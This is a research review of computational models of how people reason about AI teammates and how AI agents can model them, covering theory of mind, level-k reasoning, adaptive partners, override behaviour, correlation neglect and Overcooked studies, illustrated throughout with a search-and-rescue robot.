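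In *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003) had a "director" tell participants how to move objects around a grid. Beforehand, each participant hid an object in a bag, so they knew that the director could not know what it was. Some of the director's descriptions fitted the hidden object better than the one both people could see. For instance, the director might say "the tape", meaning a cassette, when the bag contained a roll of sticky tape. Participants often took the hidden object to be the one the director meant. According to Hawkins and Goodman (2016), in *Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use*, 71% of participants tried to move the bag at least once in four opportunities, and they tried to move it in 30% of all cases. Nobody tried to move the bag when the hidden object did not fit the description.

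The results were the same even when the director had a false belief about what was in the bag, which should have made her ignorance more obvious. *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?* (2020) points out that participants had even swapped roles with the director during practice.

Hawkins and Goodman think the director was partly to blame. The researchers had scripted her words, and a real speaker who knew that some objects were out of sight would have been more specific. They ran the task online with pairs of ordinary participants. Listeners chose the hidden object in 43% of cases when directors had to use the original script, and in 24% when directors could use their own words. Separate judges rated the directors' own descriptions as a much better fit for the right object. Most of the remaining errors involved two hairbrushes and two erasers, which people often still described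 ambiguously. Without those items, the error rate was 14% (11 of 81 cases).

This explains a good part of the original result, but the errors are still mistakes in reasoning. The director can't be asking for an object she doesn't know about, however vague her description is, so a listener who fully used her point of view would never move it.

*The division of labor in communication* (Hawkins, Gweon and Goodman, 2018) better explains why people don't always do this. Taking someone else's view requires effort, and each person decides how much to make partly by judging how much the other is making. In the paper's model, the best compromise is usually to give some weight to one's own view and some to the partner's. Two experiments fit this idea. Speakers gave more detail when they knew the listener could see objects that they couldn't. Listeners paired with an unhelpful scripted speaker made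 fewer errors as the task went on, presumably because they learned to make more of the effort themselves.

If that is right, people partly choose how deeply they reason about each other, and that depth can change within a few minutes. An AI agent that has seen a rescuer ignore its point of view once shouldn't conclude that she always will. The agent can also save her the effort of considering its point of view. For example, if a robot's camera shows one ladder but there may be others behind her, the robot should ask for "the aluminium ladder by the lift", even though "the ladder" would be clear from where it stands.

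### A rescue task with a level-2 partner

Level-k reasoning assumes that people already know what each outcome is worth. Rescuers often have to learn this as they go, so their choices change with experience, and an AI teammate has to predict those changes. *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind* (Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez, 2025) combines level-k reasoning with *instance-based learning*, a theory of how people decide by remembering what happened before.

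In this theory a person stores each experience as an *instance*, which records the situation, what she did and how it turned out. To judge an option, she averages the outcomes she remembers, giving more weight to memories that come to mind more easily:

V(a) = Σ_i P_i × u_i

P_i = exp(A_i / T) / Σ_j exp(A_j / T)

A_i = ln Σ_j (t − t_ij)^(−d) + μ Σ_k w_k (Sim_k − 1) + noise

V(a) is the value she expects from action a, u_i is the outcome stored in instance i, and P_i is the weight it gets. The weight depends on the memory's *activation*, A_i, which has three parts:

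- *Recency and frequency.* Each time she has met the instance adds something to its activation, and this contribution fades with the time since then, t − t_ij. The parameter d sets how fast it fades.
- *Similarity.* Sim_k says how closely the remembered situation matches the present one on feature k, for example the size of the room. The weight w_k says how much that feature matters, and μ says how much similarity matters overall.
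- *Noise*, which makes recall somewhat unpredictable.

The temperature T controls how much more weight the most active memories get. Suppose a rescuer has been in two rooms just like the one in front of her. Two turns ago the team saved 60 people, and eight turns ago it saved 90. With the standard settings (d = 0.5 and T ≈ 0.35) and no noise, the recent memory gets 88% of the weight, so she expects about 64. If she weighted both memories equally, she would expect 75. The model predicts that one recent disappointment can put her off a good room, and that the effect will wear off.

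Seow and colleagues tested this in a game in which a medic and a firefighter rescue people from a burning building. On each turn, both choose one of two rooms at the same moment. The rooms differ in size, distance from the entrance and intensity of the fire. The number of people in a room depends on its size:

people in the room = 150 / (1 + exp(−0.01 × (size − 400)))

The number that each player can rescue depends on the fire and the distance:

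firefighter = 40 − fire − 0.05 × distance

medic = 70 − 5 × fire − 0.1 × distance

If the medic and firefighter choose the same room, the firefighter holds back the flames, and the medic loses only one rescue per unit of fire instead of five. But together they can't rescue more people than the room contains. For example, if two identical rooms are at a distance of 100 and have a fire of 6, the firefighter can rescue 29 people in either room. The medic can rescue 30 alone and 54 with the firefighter's help.

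| Size of each room | People in each room | Rescued if they stay together | Rescued if they split up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 110 | 83 | 59 |
| 300 | 40 | 40 | 59 |

The players see the features of the rooms but not the formulas. The game has 90 turns, 30 of each of three kinds. The team does best on "together" turns if both players choose the same room, and on "separate" turns if they choose different rooms. On "individual" turns, one room is the better choice whatever the partner does.

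Seow and colleagues built two agents from the memory model. The level-1 agent remembers which rooms it chose and what the team scored, and ignores its partner. The level-2 agent uses a copy of the level-1 agent to predict its partner's choice, then picks the room that has worked best in combination with the predicted one. After each turn, it adds the partner's actual choice and the team's score to the copy's memory.

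When the agents played each other, a level-1 agent and a level-2 agent made the best team. Their advantage was clearest on separate turns, where pairs at the same level did badly, and smaller on together turns. The agents' levels didn't matter on individual turns. These results are what we would expect from the two-room example.

The result did not hold when the agents played with people. Seow and colleagues recruited 240 participants online and analysed 194, after excluding 46 who failed attention checks or gave irrelevant answers. Each played with one of four partners: a level-1 agent, a level-2 agent, an agent that chose at random, or one that always chose optimally. On a scale from 0 (the worst possible score for a turn) to 1 (the best), teams averaged 0.64 with the level-2 agent and 0.65 with the level-1 agent. They averaged 0.54 with the random partner and 0.86 with the optimal one,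 so a better partner could have raised scores considerably.

The level-2 agent's task should have been easy, because participants could not see what their partner had chosen. The researchers hid these choices to keep people from reasoning above level 1 and to check whether the level-1 model described them. The participants' bonus also depended only on individual turns, so they had little reason to coordinate.

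The results don't rule out a small benefit. Seow and colleagues estimated the difference between the two agents at −0.009, with a standard error of 0.008. This estimate averages over all three kinds of turn, so a gain on separate turns alone would look only a third as large. The analysis also appears to treat all 17,460 turns as independent, although each person played ninety, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

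The failure probably occurred because the level-1 model inside the level-2 agent did not predict people well enough. With its standard settings, the level-1 model matched at most 65% of participants' choices, and only by the end of the game, compared with 50% for guessing. With settings fitted to each person, it matched 80% by the fifth of the thirty blocks of turns.

The two-room example shows how much this difference can matter. If a robot is 65% sure that its partner will go to the near room, it saves 0.25 more people on average by going to the far room than to the near one. If it is 80% sure, the average gain is one person, so 15 percentage points of accuracy can make the prediction four times as valuable.

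The 80% figure overstates how well the model would predict a new person's choices. The researchers fitted five settings to each person's choices, then measured the match on those same choices. An AI agent meeting a new rescuer has no earlier choices to fit, so 65% is the more realistic figure for a first mission, and the agent may need many turns to do better.

Seow and colleagues then tested whether the better-fitting model would have helped by simulating games in which agents with fitted settings played alongside the participants' recorded choices. The fitted level-2 agent did better than the standard one, but only on separate turns, and its advantage grew as the game went on. However, an agent that simply acts as an accurate model of a person does can be a bad partner. The fitted level-1 agent did worse on separate turns because it imitated its partner more closely and so followed them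 into the same room more often.

This recovers some of the predicted benefit, but the simulation was almost certain to favour the fitted model because the researchers had already fitted it to the same choices. The recorded participants also could not react to their new partner. A real person whose scores improved would have stored different memories and might then have chosen different rooms.

Seow and colleagues mention another possibility, that some people reasoned above level 1 even without seeing their partner's choices. These people could have inferred something about their partner from the scores. The fitted settings did not differ significantly between people with level-1 and level-2 partners, but the fitted model was itself a level-1 model, so this result doesn't rule out higher-level reasoning.

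### Agents that estimate a partner's order

If the right depth of reasoning depends on the partner, an AI agent could try to work it out during the task. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, built agents that do this. They measure this depth in orders, and their order-0 agent ignores its partner's mind and chooses what looks best in the current situation. They stop at order two, partly because earlier work, including Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), suggests that people rarely go further.

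Mu and colleagues call two agents "aligned" if their orders are one apart. Their simplest task shows why equal orders don't work. Two agents repeatedly choose A or B, and each scores five points when the choices differ. They start with the same choice. Two order-0 agents each switch to the opposite of what the other just chose, so their choices match again. Two order-1 agents each predict that the other will switch, so both keep their choice and still match. An order-0 agent and an order-1 agent succeed on the next turn, because the order-0 agent switches and the order-1 agent doesn't.

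The adaptive agent proceeds as follows:

1. It runs three imaginary partners, of orders zero, one and two, and notes what each would do next.
2. It adopts one of these predictions, based on how often each imaginary partner has been right so far.
3. It chooses the action that goes best with that prediction.
4. It observes what the partner really does and marks down every imaginary partner that was wrong.

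The second step has two versions. *Follow-the-leader* always picks the imaginary partner with the fewest mistakes. *Hedge* keeps a weight for each partner, multiplies it by about 0.37 after every mistake, and picks a partner at random in proportion to the weights. If only the order-one partner has predicted correctly, its chance of being picked rises from 33% to 58% after one action and 91% after three.

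The agent learns only from actions on which the imaginary partners disagree. In one cooking game, its weights did not change for the first four steps, because the cooks did nothing that required coordination. At the fifth step, both wanted the same spot by the pot. An order-0 partner would push ahead and an order-1 partner would wait, so the adaptive agent could start to tell which it was working with. This was a critical decision point, like the junction in the rescuer example, but it gave evidence about how a teammate reasons about her partner rather than about her goals.

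Mu and colleagues built all the agents in these main tests from the same language model and ran each pairing thirty times. The table covers three of the tasks: the A-or-B game where agents remember only the last round, a narrow grid where one agent must step aside to let the other pass, and a cooking game where two cooks share one pot. A score equal to the step limit means the pair failed.

| Pair | A-or-B game (points out of 75) | Narrow grid (steps, limit 30) | Cooking (steps, limit 100) |
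|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed orders, one apart | 75 | 7–8 | 44–51 |
| Fixed orders, equal or two apart | 0 | 30 | 84–100 |
| Follow-the-leader with a fixed partner | 70–75 | 7–11 | 44–52 |
| Hedge with a fixed partner | 70–73 | 8–10 | 46–58 |
| Two follow-the-leader agents | 0 | 27 | 51 |
| Two hedge agents | 68 | 9 | 51 |

When the partner's order was fixed, both adaptive agents did almost as well as an agent that had the right order from the start, and far better than agents in a pair with the wrong orders. In the A-or-B game, they typically needed one round to work out that the partner was of order one.

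None of the partners was human, and the gains shrink when the partner doesn't reason in orders. In the cooking game, Mu and colleagues also mixed their agents with two of this kind, a simple planner and an agent trained by reinforcement learning. Averaged over different partners, the follow-the-leader agent needed 48 steps, the trained agent 49, and agents with a fixed order between 56 and 65. Adapting was clearly better than committing to a wrong order, but hardly better than using a trained agent with no explicit theory of mind.

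Depth also matters less when there are more ways to succeed. With three options instead of two, and with the language model set to answer more randomly, mismatched pairs scored 35 to 66 points and matched pairs scored 47 to 74, so some matched pairs did worse than some mismatched ones. A real search may be closer to this version than to the two-option one, because most rooms in a large building are neither the best nor the worst place to go, and a rescuer's choices are not perfectly consistent.

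The adaptive agents did worst when follow-the-leader was paired with itself. Both agents revised their estimates in the same way at the same time, so each adapted to a partner that had just changed. Hedge mostly avoided this because its random choices eventually put the two agents out of step. A rescuer and a robot could have the same problem if they are both trying to predict each other. Since the adaptive agents did well with every fixed partner, it may be better for only one of the two to adapt. For example, if the robot always takes the far room, the rescuer has to learn that only once.

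## What the human believes about the AI teammate

Once a rescuer has learned that her robot always takes the far room, she will leave that room to it. A model of her fitted to her first few missions will then predict her badly because her expectations of the robot have changed, even though her goals, memory and foresight are the same as before. Any model that treats her behaviour as fixed has this weakness, because the robot's actions influence what she does.

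The human's expectations of the robot can also be wrong. She may misread what it is trying to do, underestimate its sensors, or not realise that its advice is based on a clue she already has.

### Helping people guess the AI's goal

*On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a person and an AI agent who need a hydrant and an extinguisher to put out a fire. Each can fetch one, and they can't talk. The hydrant is the tool closest to the person. An agent that expects her to always take the nearest tool will make the long trip to the extinguisher. If it expects her to watch where it is going, it can head for the hydrant and leave the extinguisher to her, which is quicker.

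The human model has two layers. The lower layer is a neural network trained on people's recorded moves to predict the next move of someone with a given goal. The upper layer assumes that the person expects the AI agent to move as a person with the same goal would, and that she infers its goal from its moves. This is inverse planning with the roles reversed, since the AI agent is modelling how the person infers the AI's goal. Suppose she starts with no idea which tool the AI agent wants, and thinks each step it takes is four times as likely if it wants the hydrant. After two steps, she will be 94% sure it wants the hydrant.

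To plan with this model, the AI agent practises with a simulated person who watches its moves, updates her guess about its goal, and picks her own goal to match. The agent earns a reward only if the two goals fit together, so it learns to make moves that help her guess its goal, even when they don't bring it closer to that goal.

In the main game, two players move on a grid of 64 squares and score if both reach the same shape, a star or a triangle, within 20 moves without colliding. When the researchers told 190 people which shape to aim for, the network predicted 79% of the moves of people it had not trained on, compared with 45% for a model that assumed the shortest path. In a later experiment, nobody told the participants where to go. The network predicted 61% of their moves when given a random goal and 73% when given the goal that the belief model inferred. This improvement is good evidence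 that people were acting on a guess about the AI.

In a simpler game, though, 200 people watched an agent move and guessed which of two goals it was heading for, and they were right only 59% of the time. The belief model's predictions matched their guesses 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a version in which people expect the agent to move optimally. But the belief model was overconfident. Its average loss was 0.75, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by always giving each goal a 50% chance.

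Yu and colleagues therefore tried to make the AI agent's goal easier to infer. During training, they gave the agent a bonus whenever its moves would lead the simulated observer to the right goal. Another 300 people watched agents in the main game. They identified the goals of ordinary agents 55% to 60% of the time, and did significantly better with agents trained with the bonus.

The final test was whether this helps a team. These are the average scores in 10,000 simulated games:

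| Simulated person | AI trained with copies of itself | AI that models behaviour | AI that models behaviour and beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores what the AI is doing | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Infers the AI's goal | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

Modelling a person's beliefs about the AI is a bad choice if the person has no useful beliefs to model. Based on these figures, it is worthwhile if more than about a third of people try to infer the AI's goal.

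Yu and colleagues then had 400 people each play thirty games with one of five agents. The agent that modelled beliefs did best, significantly better than the one that modelled only behaviour (p < 0.0001). In one layout it started by moving up, towards its star, and 10 of 12 people went to their own star. The agent trained with copies of itself moved down, which gave people little information, and only 5 of 13 ended up at the matching goal. The researchers chose this layout because the difference was large. In another layout, most agents waited for the person to commit, and the choice of agent made little difference.

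A second game, with 300 people, gave the same ranking, which is more surprising. In simulations of that game, the belief-modelling agent scored only 0.46 with simulated people who ignored it, against 0.76 for the agent that modelled only behaviour. It did so badly with them that about 85% of people would have to infer its goal for it to come out ahead. It still came out ahead with real people, so either most of them were watching the AI, or those who weren't were easier to work with than the simulated ones.

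People may also predict an AI agent less precisely than this model assumes. *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave* (Parekh, Bramblett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a driver expects a robot car to "merge left" or "stay in lane", without predicting its exact steering. The paper's network must assign each stretch of driving to one of a few patterns before it predicts what comes next. When 22 people were asked to predict a robot's next three moves, this network matched their predictions more closely than one without the restriction.

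It is less clear that coarseness was the reason. The restricted network was also better at predicting where cars went in recorded traffic, so it may have matched people's predictions because both were fairly accurate.

### When the human can overrule the AI

A rescuer who distrusts the robot's plan may simply stop it. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, model this as a game in which the AI agent proposes each action and the person either allows it or overrides it. She overrides if

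value of her preferred action − value of the AI's action > cost of overriding

where both values are her own estimates. The cost stands for the effort of taking over. She is also optimistic about the AI agent, in that she assumes it will do what she would do from the next step on. She therefore judges each proposal separately and doesn't ask where the AI's whole plan is leading.

In one simulation, a person has asked a self-driving car to take them to a vegan restaurant. The shortest route passes a doughnut shop, and whenever the shop is close they give in and regret it later. The car's AI agent knows people can have this bias, but has to work out from the overrides how strong it is and how much this person minds taking over (the override cost). With an override cost between 0.21 and 0.4, the person stops the car at the doughnut shop but lets it make a detour that avoids the shop, because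 saving two steps isn't worth an override. After a few failed attempts at the direct route, the AI agent learns to take the detour. Below that range, the person overrides the AI agent whenever they disagree, and nothing it does helps.

In another simulation, the person overestimated how often actions fail. The AI agent worked out the error within about ten steps and then did better than either the person alone or an AI agent that ignored the person's overrides. When the person had the correct beliefs instead, the AI agent learned from being overruled. Both tests used simulated people.

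In both simulations, the person and the AI agent could see the same situation and agreed on what it was. When teammates can't see everything, they also face what Çelikok and colleagues call the *belief alignment problem*. Even if two teammates want the same thing and get the same readings from the same sensor, they will draw different conclusions if they disagree about how reliable the sensor is.

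Suppose the robot has a heat sensor that detects people through walls and is right 95% of the time, but the rescuer thinks it is right only 55% of the time. Both start with a 50% estimate that there is a casualty behind a wall. After one positive reading, the robot's estimate is 95% and hers is 55%. If she won't let it break through until she is 90% sure, it needs eleven positive readings. At thirty seconds each, that takes five and a half minutes, and it might be quicker to walk round and look. Çelikok and colleagues give the example of a rover that could test rocks from a distance, but whose human partner trusts only measurements taken on top of each rock.

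They also analyse when such disagreements shrink. Let D be the divergence between the two sets of beliefs. If the world changes by itself and nobody observes anything,

D afterwards ≤ (1 − α) × D before

where α measures how quickly random change makes old information irrelevant. In a building where casualties can't move, α is zero and waiting achieves nothing. Only further observations can bring the beliefs together, and these take time. The AI agent may therefore be right and still have no affordable way to help.

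This conclusion depends on the person never changing her mind about the sensor, but a real rescuer might. If she thought its accuracy was equally likely to be 55% or 95%, five correct readings on rooms she could look into would make her 94% sure of the higher figure. The robot could give this demonstration before the mission, and it would save time at every wall.

### Acting in order to be understood

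The person interprets the AI agent's behavior, but she also knows that the agent is interpreting hers. A rescuer who wants the robot to clear the right-hand corridor might walk over and tap the rubble there before she turns left, solely to show the robot what she wants.

A *literal* human does whatever is best for the task, while a *teaching* (or pedagogic) human also considers what the robot will infer. A robot that expects to be taught infers more from each action, which helps if the person is teaching but misleads the robot if she isn't.

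Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which assumption is safer when the robot doesn't know. They prove that it is the literal one, provided that the person and the robot share the same reward. The proof compares the two possible mistakes:

1. Start with a literal person and a robot that correctly takes her literally. By definition, this robot is the best partner for her. If it starts to treat her as a teacher, the score can only fall or stay the same.
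2. Go back to the same pair, and let the person start teaching. She chooses the actions that work best with a robot that takes her literally, so the score can only rise or stay the same.
3. A robot that wrongly assumes a literal human therefore does at least as well as one that wrongly assumes a teacher.

In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) argue for assuming that the human is a teacher. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, with the person going first. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

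Suppose the robot thinks there is a 20% chance that the person wants the wide shape, and she puts her block at the side. A literal person who wanted the wide shape would always do this, and one who wanted the tall shape would do it half the time. The robot's estimate rises only to 33%, so it puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she wanted the wide shape, she had no way to get it. Even a perfectly rational person can't raise the estimate further, because the side is a good place to start for both shapes.

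A teacher who wants the tall shape avoids this ambiguity by starting on top. A robot that expects teaching can then take a block at the side to mean the wide shape. With 2 points for a finished shape that the person wanted and 0 for the other one, the average scores are:

| | Robot assumes a literal human | Robot assumes a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| The human is literal | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| The human teaches | 1.6 | 2.0 |

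The table is consistent with Milli and Dragan's theorem, since the lowest score comes from wrongly assuming that the person is teaching. But the theorem only compares the two mistakes, and leaves out how common each kind of person is and how much the robot gains when its assumption is right. Here the teaching assumption is better if more than half of people teach. That threshold would be 78% if the wide shape had a prior of 10%, and 14% if the prior were 30%.

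Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also give an argument that doesn't depend on averages. If the robot expects teaching, anyone who wants the wide shape can get it, whether or not they mean to teach. They consider this a safety matter, because the person can always correct the robot's initial assumptions. The drawback is that literal people who want the tall shape get the wrong one half the time.

The proof that this method gives the best possible teamwork holds only under strict conditions. Every goal must have an action that a teacher would choose for that goal alone, and choosing it must carry no penalty. Both partners must know the list of goals and how likely the robot thinks each one is. The person must also be almost perfectly rational, because the difference she has to notice between her options can be tiny. She decides what to do by imagining how a literal robot would respond. If her own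 reliability is 5, a block at the side raises the robot's estimate for the wide shape from 20% to 71% when she imagines a fairly erratic robot (β = 1), but only to 26% when she imagines a reliable one (β = 5). With the reliable robot, either first move would work almost equally well for her, so her choice is mostly random.

Tapping the rubble nearly meets the conditions because it takes a second and has no other purpose, but turning left doesn't, because she might do that for any of five reasons.

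### Advice that repeats what someone already knows

The rescuer may also be wrong about where the robot's information comes from. Suppose she has to choose between two rooms. She hears tapping from the left, which makes that room three times as likely as the other to hold the casualty. Fresh footprints, which only she has seen, make the right-hand room five times as likely. Together, these put the odds at 5 to 3 in favour of the right. The robot's microphone has picked up the same tapping, and the robot advises her, accurately on that evidence, that the left is three times as likely. If she treats this advice as new evidence, she counts the tapping twice, so the odds become 9 to 5 in favour of the left and she goes to the less likely room.

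Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, study this mistake, known as *correlation neglect*. In the model, someone who makes it decides between two answers by the sign of

ℓ_H + β × ℓ_A

Here ℓ_H and ℓ_A are the log-odds that the person and the AI would each reach alone, and β is now her trust in the AI. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that she already has. The correct weights depend on λ, but the weights she uses don't. Each partner also has a capability τ, which determines how often they would be right alone. A partner with a capability of 1 would be right 76% of the time.

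In Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, the same team had stated the general principle that advice does harm when the cost of misusing it exceeds the value of the new information in it. The later paper turns this into a rule with two thresholds:

advice helps the person if τ_A > τ_H × (β + 2λ − 2) / β

the AI does better alone if τ_A > τ_H × [2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ)] / (4βλ)

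The table gives the AI's capability as a multiple of the person's. Below the first threshold, the AI should not give advice. Between the two thresholds it should advise, and above the second it should decide alone.

| Overlap | Trust | Say nothing | Advise | Let the AI decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | Never | Up to 1.62 | Above 1.62 |
| 50% | 0.5 | Never | Up to 1.41 | Above 1.41 |
| 90% | 1 | Below 0.80 | 0.80 to 1.07 | Above 1.07 |
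| 90% | 0.5 | Below 0.60 | 0.60 to 1.05 | Above 1.05 |

Lower trust partly offsets the double counting, so full trust isn't always the right target. Lower trust also means the person makes less use of a strong AI, so the AI working alone outperforms the team sooner.

MIT's press release, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (WebWire, 30 November 2026), goes further than the theorem by saying that high overlap and strong neglect make the team do worse than either partner would alone. In the model, the team can do worse than the better partner but never worse than both. With trust at 1, the formulas also imply that advice lowers a person's accuracy by at most about 1.4 percentage points.

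Kong and colleagues reanalysed ChatBench, a study in which people answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, saw an AI's answer, and then answered again. In 2,199 such cases, accuracy rose from 61% to 82%, but people gave the AI's answers only about 28.5% of the weight they deserved. Teams using GPT-4o, a strong model when the data was collected, reached 85%, while the AI alone would have reached 88%. Teams using the weaker Llama-3.1-8b did about as well as the AI alone.

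The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. At the measured level of trust, advice could do harm only if the overlap exceeded 86%. The data ruled out the possibility that people ignored the overlap completely, but couldn't show how aware of it they were. The main problem in this study was that people ignored good advice.

Double counting could matter more when both partners look at the same evidence. Amin and colleagues cite a study in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some cases. In a search, a robot can make double counting less likely by reporting the clue along with the conclusion. If it says "I can hear tapping on the left", the rescuer can recognise it as the tapping she has already heard.

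### Training for partners who adapt

All these models specify in advance what the person believes and how she revises it. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, instead train an AI agent with partners that change in response to it. They use a cooking game in which two cooks must settle on one of three salads without talking, and each salad needs an ingredient from both. The training has three stages:

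1. The researchers write simple cooks that always make the same salad.
2. They train a set of adaptive partners with these cooks. Each partner has to find out which salad the other cook is making and join in.
3. They freeze the adaptive partners, so that these still respond during a game but no longer learn from one game to the next, and train the final agent with them.

The freezing keeps the agents from developing signals that nobody else understands, as agents tend to do when they learn together. Agents trained together succeeded in every game with their training partners but in only 19% of games with partners they hadn't trained with.

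With unfamiliar adaptive partners, the final agent succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 63% for the same design trained only with the fixed cooks. Five other designs also improved, from 35–56% to 68–92%. The benefit therefore comes mainly from the training partners rather than the agent's design.

Twenty-five people then played ten games with this agent and ten with PACE, an existing method that tries to identify its partner's type and was trained in the usual way. In this small study, teams completed 80% of orders with the new agent and 52% with PACE (p = 0.024). Results improved over each run of five games with the new agent but stayed flat with PACE. People also felt less rushed with the new agent.

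The agent may have succeeded without understanding how people adapt. The adaptive partners had learned to wait and see, so the agent learned to go first. It committed to a salad before its partner in 80% of simulated games, and when it led, the partner usually followed. Agents trained with the fixed cooks succeeded with such cooks about 95% of the time. This suggests that a robot that always made the same salad might have done just as well with the adaptive partners, but the user study didn't include such a robot.

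Stubbornness would not work in a harder version, in which each partner can make only some of the salads. The agent succeeded 77% of the time in this version, against 28% to 41% for the other designs with their usual training. It learned to pick up one ingredient and watch. A partner who could make that salad typically fetched the matching ingredient after 12 steps, and one who couldn't took 29. A robot could test a rescuer the same way, by starting on the right-hand rubble and watching whether she carries on to the left. But the salad-making agent was much better at guessing right than at recovering from a wrong guess. When its first ingredient didn't suit the partner, it switched in 61% of games, and only 21% of those ended in success.

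## Models of the mind compared with predictors learned from data

The salad-making agent did well with people without being given a model of what they want or believe. In Kim and colleagues' traffic simulations, a network that copied people's actions predicted them better than any model of their planning did. Designers can therefore choose whether to model a teammate's mind.

A *goal-based model*, the kind that inverse planning uses, is most useful when data is scarce or the situation is new. If the robot knows that the rescuer avoids collisions, it can predict that she will step aside when it drives out of a doorway, even if nobody has recorded her in that situation.

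Designers fit a *learned predictor* to records of what people did, without assuming that people have goals. Given thousands of recorded missions, it could learn habits that no designer would think to include, such as a crew's tendency to search rooms clockwise.

The robot can also do without a human model. Its designers let it practise in simulation with many artificial partners and reward it when the team does well. This produces a policy for the robot instead of a prediction about the rescuer. The method requires no recordings of people, and the designers don't have to decide in advance which of the rescuer's limits matter. But it works only if she behaves at least roughly like some of the simulated partners.

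### Merging in front of another driver

*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz et al., 2019) compared a goal-based model, a learned predictor and a method with no human model in a simulated driving task. A robot car is in the middle lane of a three-lane road. Two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes, and a human driver approaches from behind in the middle or left lane. The robot scores highest if it pulls into the left lane in front of the driver, who will slow down to make room. If it lets the driver pass and merges behind, it loses time.

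The goal-based model assumes that the driver picks the plan with the highest value of

θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + θ₃φ₃ + θ₄φ₄ + θ₅φ₅

Each φ measures one thing the driver cares about: keeping clear of other cars, staying in the middle of the lane, moving forward, driving smoothly and staying on the road. The weights θ represent how much each one matters, and the robot estimates them from recorded driving. It then predicts how the driver would respond to each plan it is considering. The model makes the strong assumption that the driver knows the robot's plan.

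The learned predictor is a neural network that predicts what the driver will do from the robot's plan and the recent movements of both cars. The method with no human model learns by trial and error how the robot should steer. It is a simpler version of training with many partners, since it practises with only one simulated driver.

Both human models started with data on a person driving alone. The goal-based model could still predict, without an example, that a driver who avoids collisions would brake for a car pulling in, so the robot merged in front. The network's data included no cases of one car affecting another, so it predicted that the driver would continue without reacting, and the robot waited.

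More data did not always help. Recordings of the driver near a robot that kept a constant speed improved the goal-based model but not the network, probably because the driver reacted too mildly. The robot could also collect data from its own driving, but it never tried to merge in front, so it never recorded anyone making room. The network reached the goal-based model's level only when the researchers added recordings of the best possible driving, which the robot could not have produced without already knowing how the driver would react. Even then, the network needed about ten times as much data as the goal-based model. The trial-and-error method never came close to that level, even with several orders of magnitude more data.

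In this comparison, the simulated driver behaved exactly as the goal-based model assumed. Swamy and colleagues therefore built eight other drivers that broke its assumptions. The table describes five of them and compares the two models of the human when the robot was trained with the original driver and then tested with the new one.

| Driver | Difference from the original | Which model did better |
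|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | Plans one step ahead instead of five | Goal-based |
| Blind spots | Can't see cars outside a limited field of view | Goal-based |
| Panicking | Drives slowly and stops if a car is less than two lengths behind | Goal-based |
| Aggressive | Tries to stay in front of the robot | Goal-based |
| Over-cautious | Swerves away if the robot turns slightly towards the driver's lane | Neither: both did as well as before |

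The short-sighted and panicking drivers were slower, so it was easier to merge in front of them. The goal-based model still predicted that a merge would work, but the network predicted poorly because the situations no longer resembled its training data.

When both models could learn from the new drivers, the goal-based model again did better at first. The network caught up for most drivers but did not overtake it, even though the goal-based model's predictions were still wrong. The network gained no lead partly because those errors offset a weakness in the robot's planner, which planned only a short way ahead.

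Suppose that if the robot pulls in front of the aggressive driver, it loses 3 points over the next few steps but gains 10 later. An accurate forecast of those few steps includes the loss but not the gain, so the robot waits. The goal-based model wrongly predicts that the driver will slow down a lot, so its forecast omits the loss. The robot therefore merges and ends up 7 points better off.

This was luck, and relying on it would be dangerous, because the same false prediction could cause a crash if a driver refused to give way at all. Swamy and colleagues expect learned predictors to do better in general once they have enough data of the right kind. They also chose a task in which the driver's reaction matters. In an earlier version, the robot came up behind someone to make them move over, and most wrong predictions still led to the right plan.

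The researchers simulated all the drivers and invented their mistakes, so the study can't show how wrong a goal-based model would be about real people. I find its result about data more convincing. A predictor trained on data may never learn how people react to an action if the robot never takes it.

### Overcooked and its human players

Most tests with people have used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. In the usual research version, they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it for 20 points.

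*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced this version to show that agents trained only with copies of themselves make poor teammates. Such training works well for competitive games, where an opponent's unexpected mistake can only help, but in a shared task a partner's mistake hurts both players, especially if one was relying on the other to get it right. The agents also developed rigid habits. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, and waited there for a soup while their human partner filled the bottom one.

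The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens, and trained a network on half of the data to copy the players' actions. They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning with this network as its partner. Sixty people recruited online each played in all five kitchens with one of three agents. The agent trained with this network scored significantly higher than one trained with itself (p = 0.01) and one trained with a population of other agents (p < 0.01). It scored higher than both in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two.

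The human model predicted real people much less well than simulated ones, but it still helped. How well an agent tolerated the model's errors depended on how it used the model. In simulation, an agent that planned its moves from the model's predictions did well when the model matched its partner exactly, but got stuck in loops with a partner that imitated the half of the recordings not used to build the model. The agent trained by reinforcement learning did much better with that partner.

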